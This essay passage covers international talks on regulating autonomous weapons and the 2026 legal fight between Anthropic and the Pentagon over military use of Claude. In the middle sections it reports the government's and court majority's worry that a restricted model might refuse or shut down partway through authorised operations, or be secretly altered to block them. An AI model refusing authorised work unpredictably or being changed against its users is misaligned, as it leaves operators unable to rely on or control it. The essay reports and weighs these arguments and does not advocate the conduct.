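One country's rules do little to protect people whom another country attacks. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the expert group that finished its report in September 2026 reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

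Campaigners wanted the treaty's members to go further at their November review conference. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. One of their reasons was the erosion of accountability.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after all-night talks. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one possibility. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

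Nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Several formal meetings that week were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

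The Red Cross regretted the result and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make it easier to hold commanders responsible, because they have less excuse for effects they can predict. But states would have to agree on how predictable a weapon's effects must be and who must be able to predict them.

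The existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and commanders and states can break it by using them. A new legal instrument could still assign duties that current law leaves vague, such as the duty to know a weapon's limits before launch.

### When a developer and an army disagree

Most designers want what their military customers want, or at least don't object. An exception was Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over how the military could use the model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk,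 and he issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached different results because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

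The government argues that a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will not refuse halfway through. The court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing things the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but they held that the legal test depends on what Anthropic does, not why. People who agree with the government can add that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but cannot remove a company's chief executive.

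Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. If so, restricting that use prevents failures that commanders should fear. The company had also stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy a different product. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that openly enforcing such limits does not make a company the kind of supply chain risk that this law lets the government blacklist. In the San Francisco case, Judge Lin had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

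Much depends on whether users can predict a restriction. A munition that holds fire under a rule its commander knows about is different from one that follows a secret rule. Anthropic had declared its two limits, but the majority was also concerned about changes the company might make later. A contract could partly address this concern by requiring notice and testing before any change, but it would not resolve a disagreement about which uses are acceptable.

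The appeals court's ruling may not be final. Seventeen former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards. A think tank aligned with President Trump backed the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

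If the Pentagon had put Claude in an autonomous weapon over Anthropic's objections, and the weapon had killed civilians through the kind of error Anthropic had warned about, the officials who overrode the warning could hardly claim they did not know the risk. Anthropic would have a better excuse than a developer who had kept quiet, but the warning would not excuse it completely if it had kept supplying and maintaining the model for that use despite foreseeing the harm.

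Both sides could cite Galliott. He wants manufacturers to let their designers build in limits or turn down projects, which is roughly what Anthropic did. But he also thinks it can be wrong for designers to refuse, on their own authority, what the state and the public have asked of them. The June memo makes it harder to build in limits, since it orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A company that objects to one military use may have to choose between accepting every lawful use and, as Forge would prefer, not working for the military at all.
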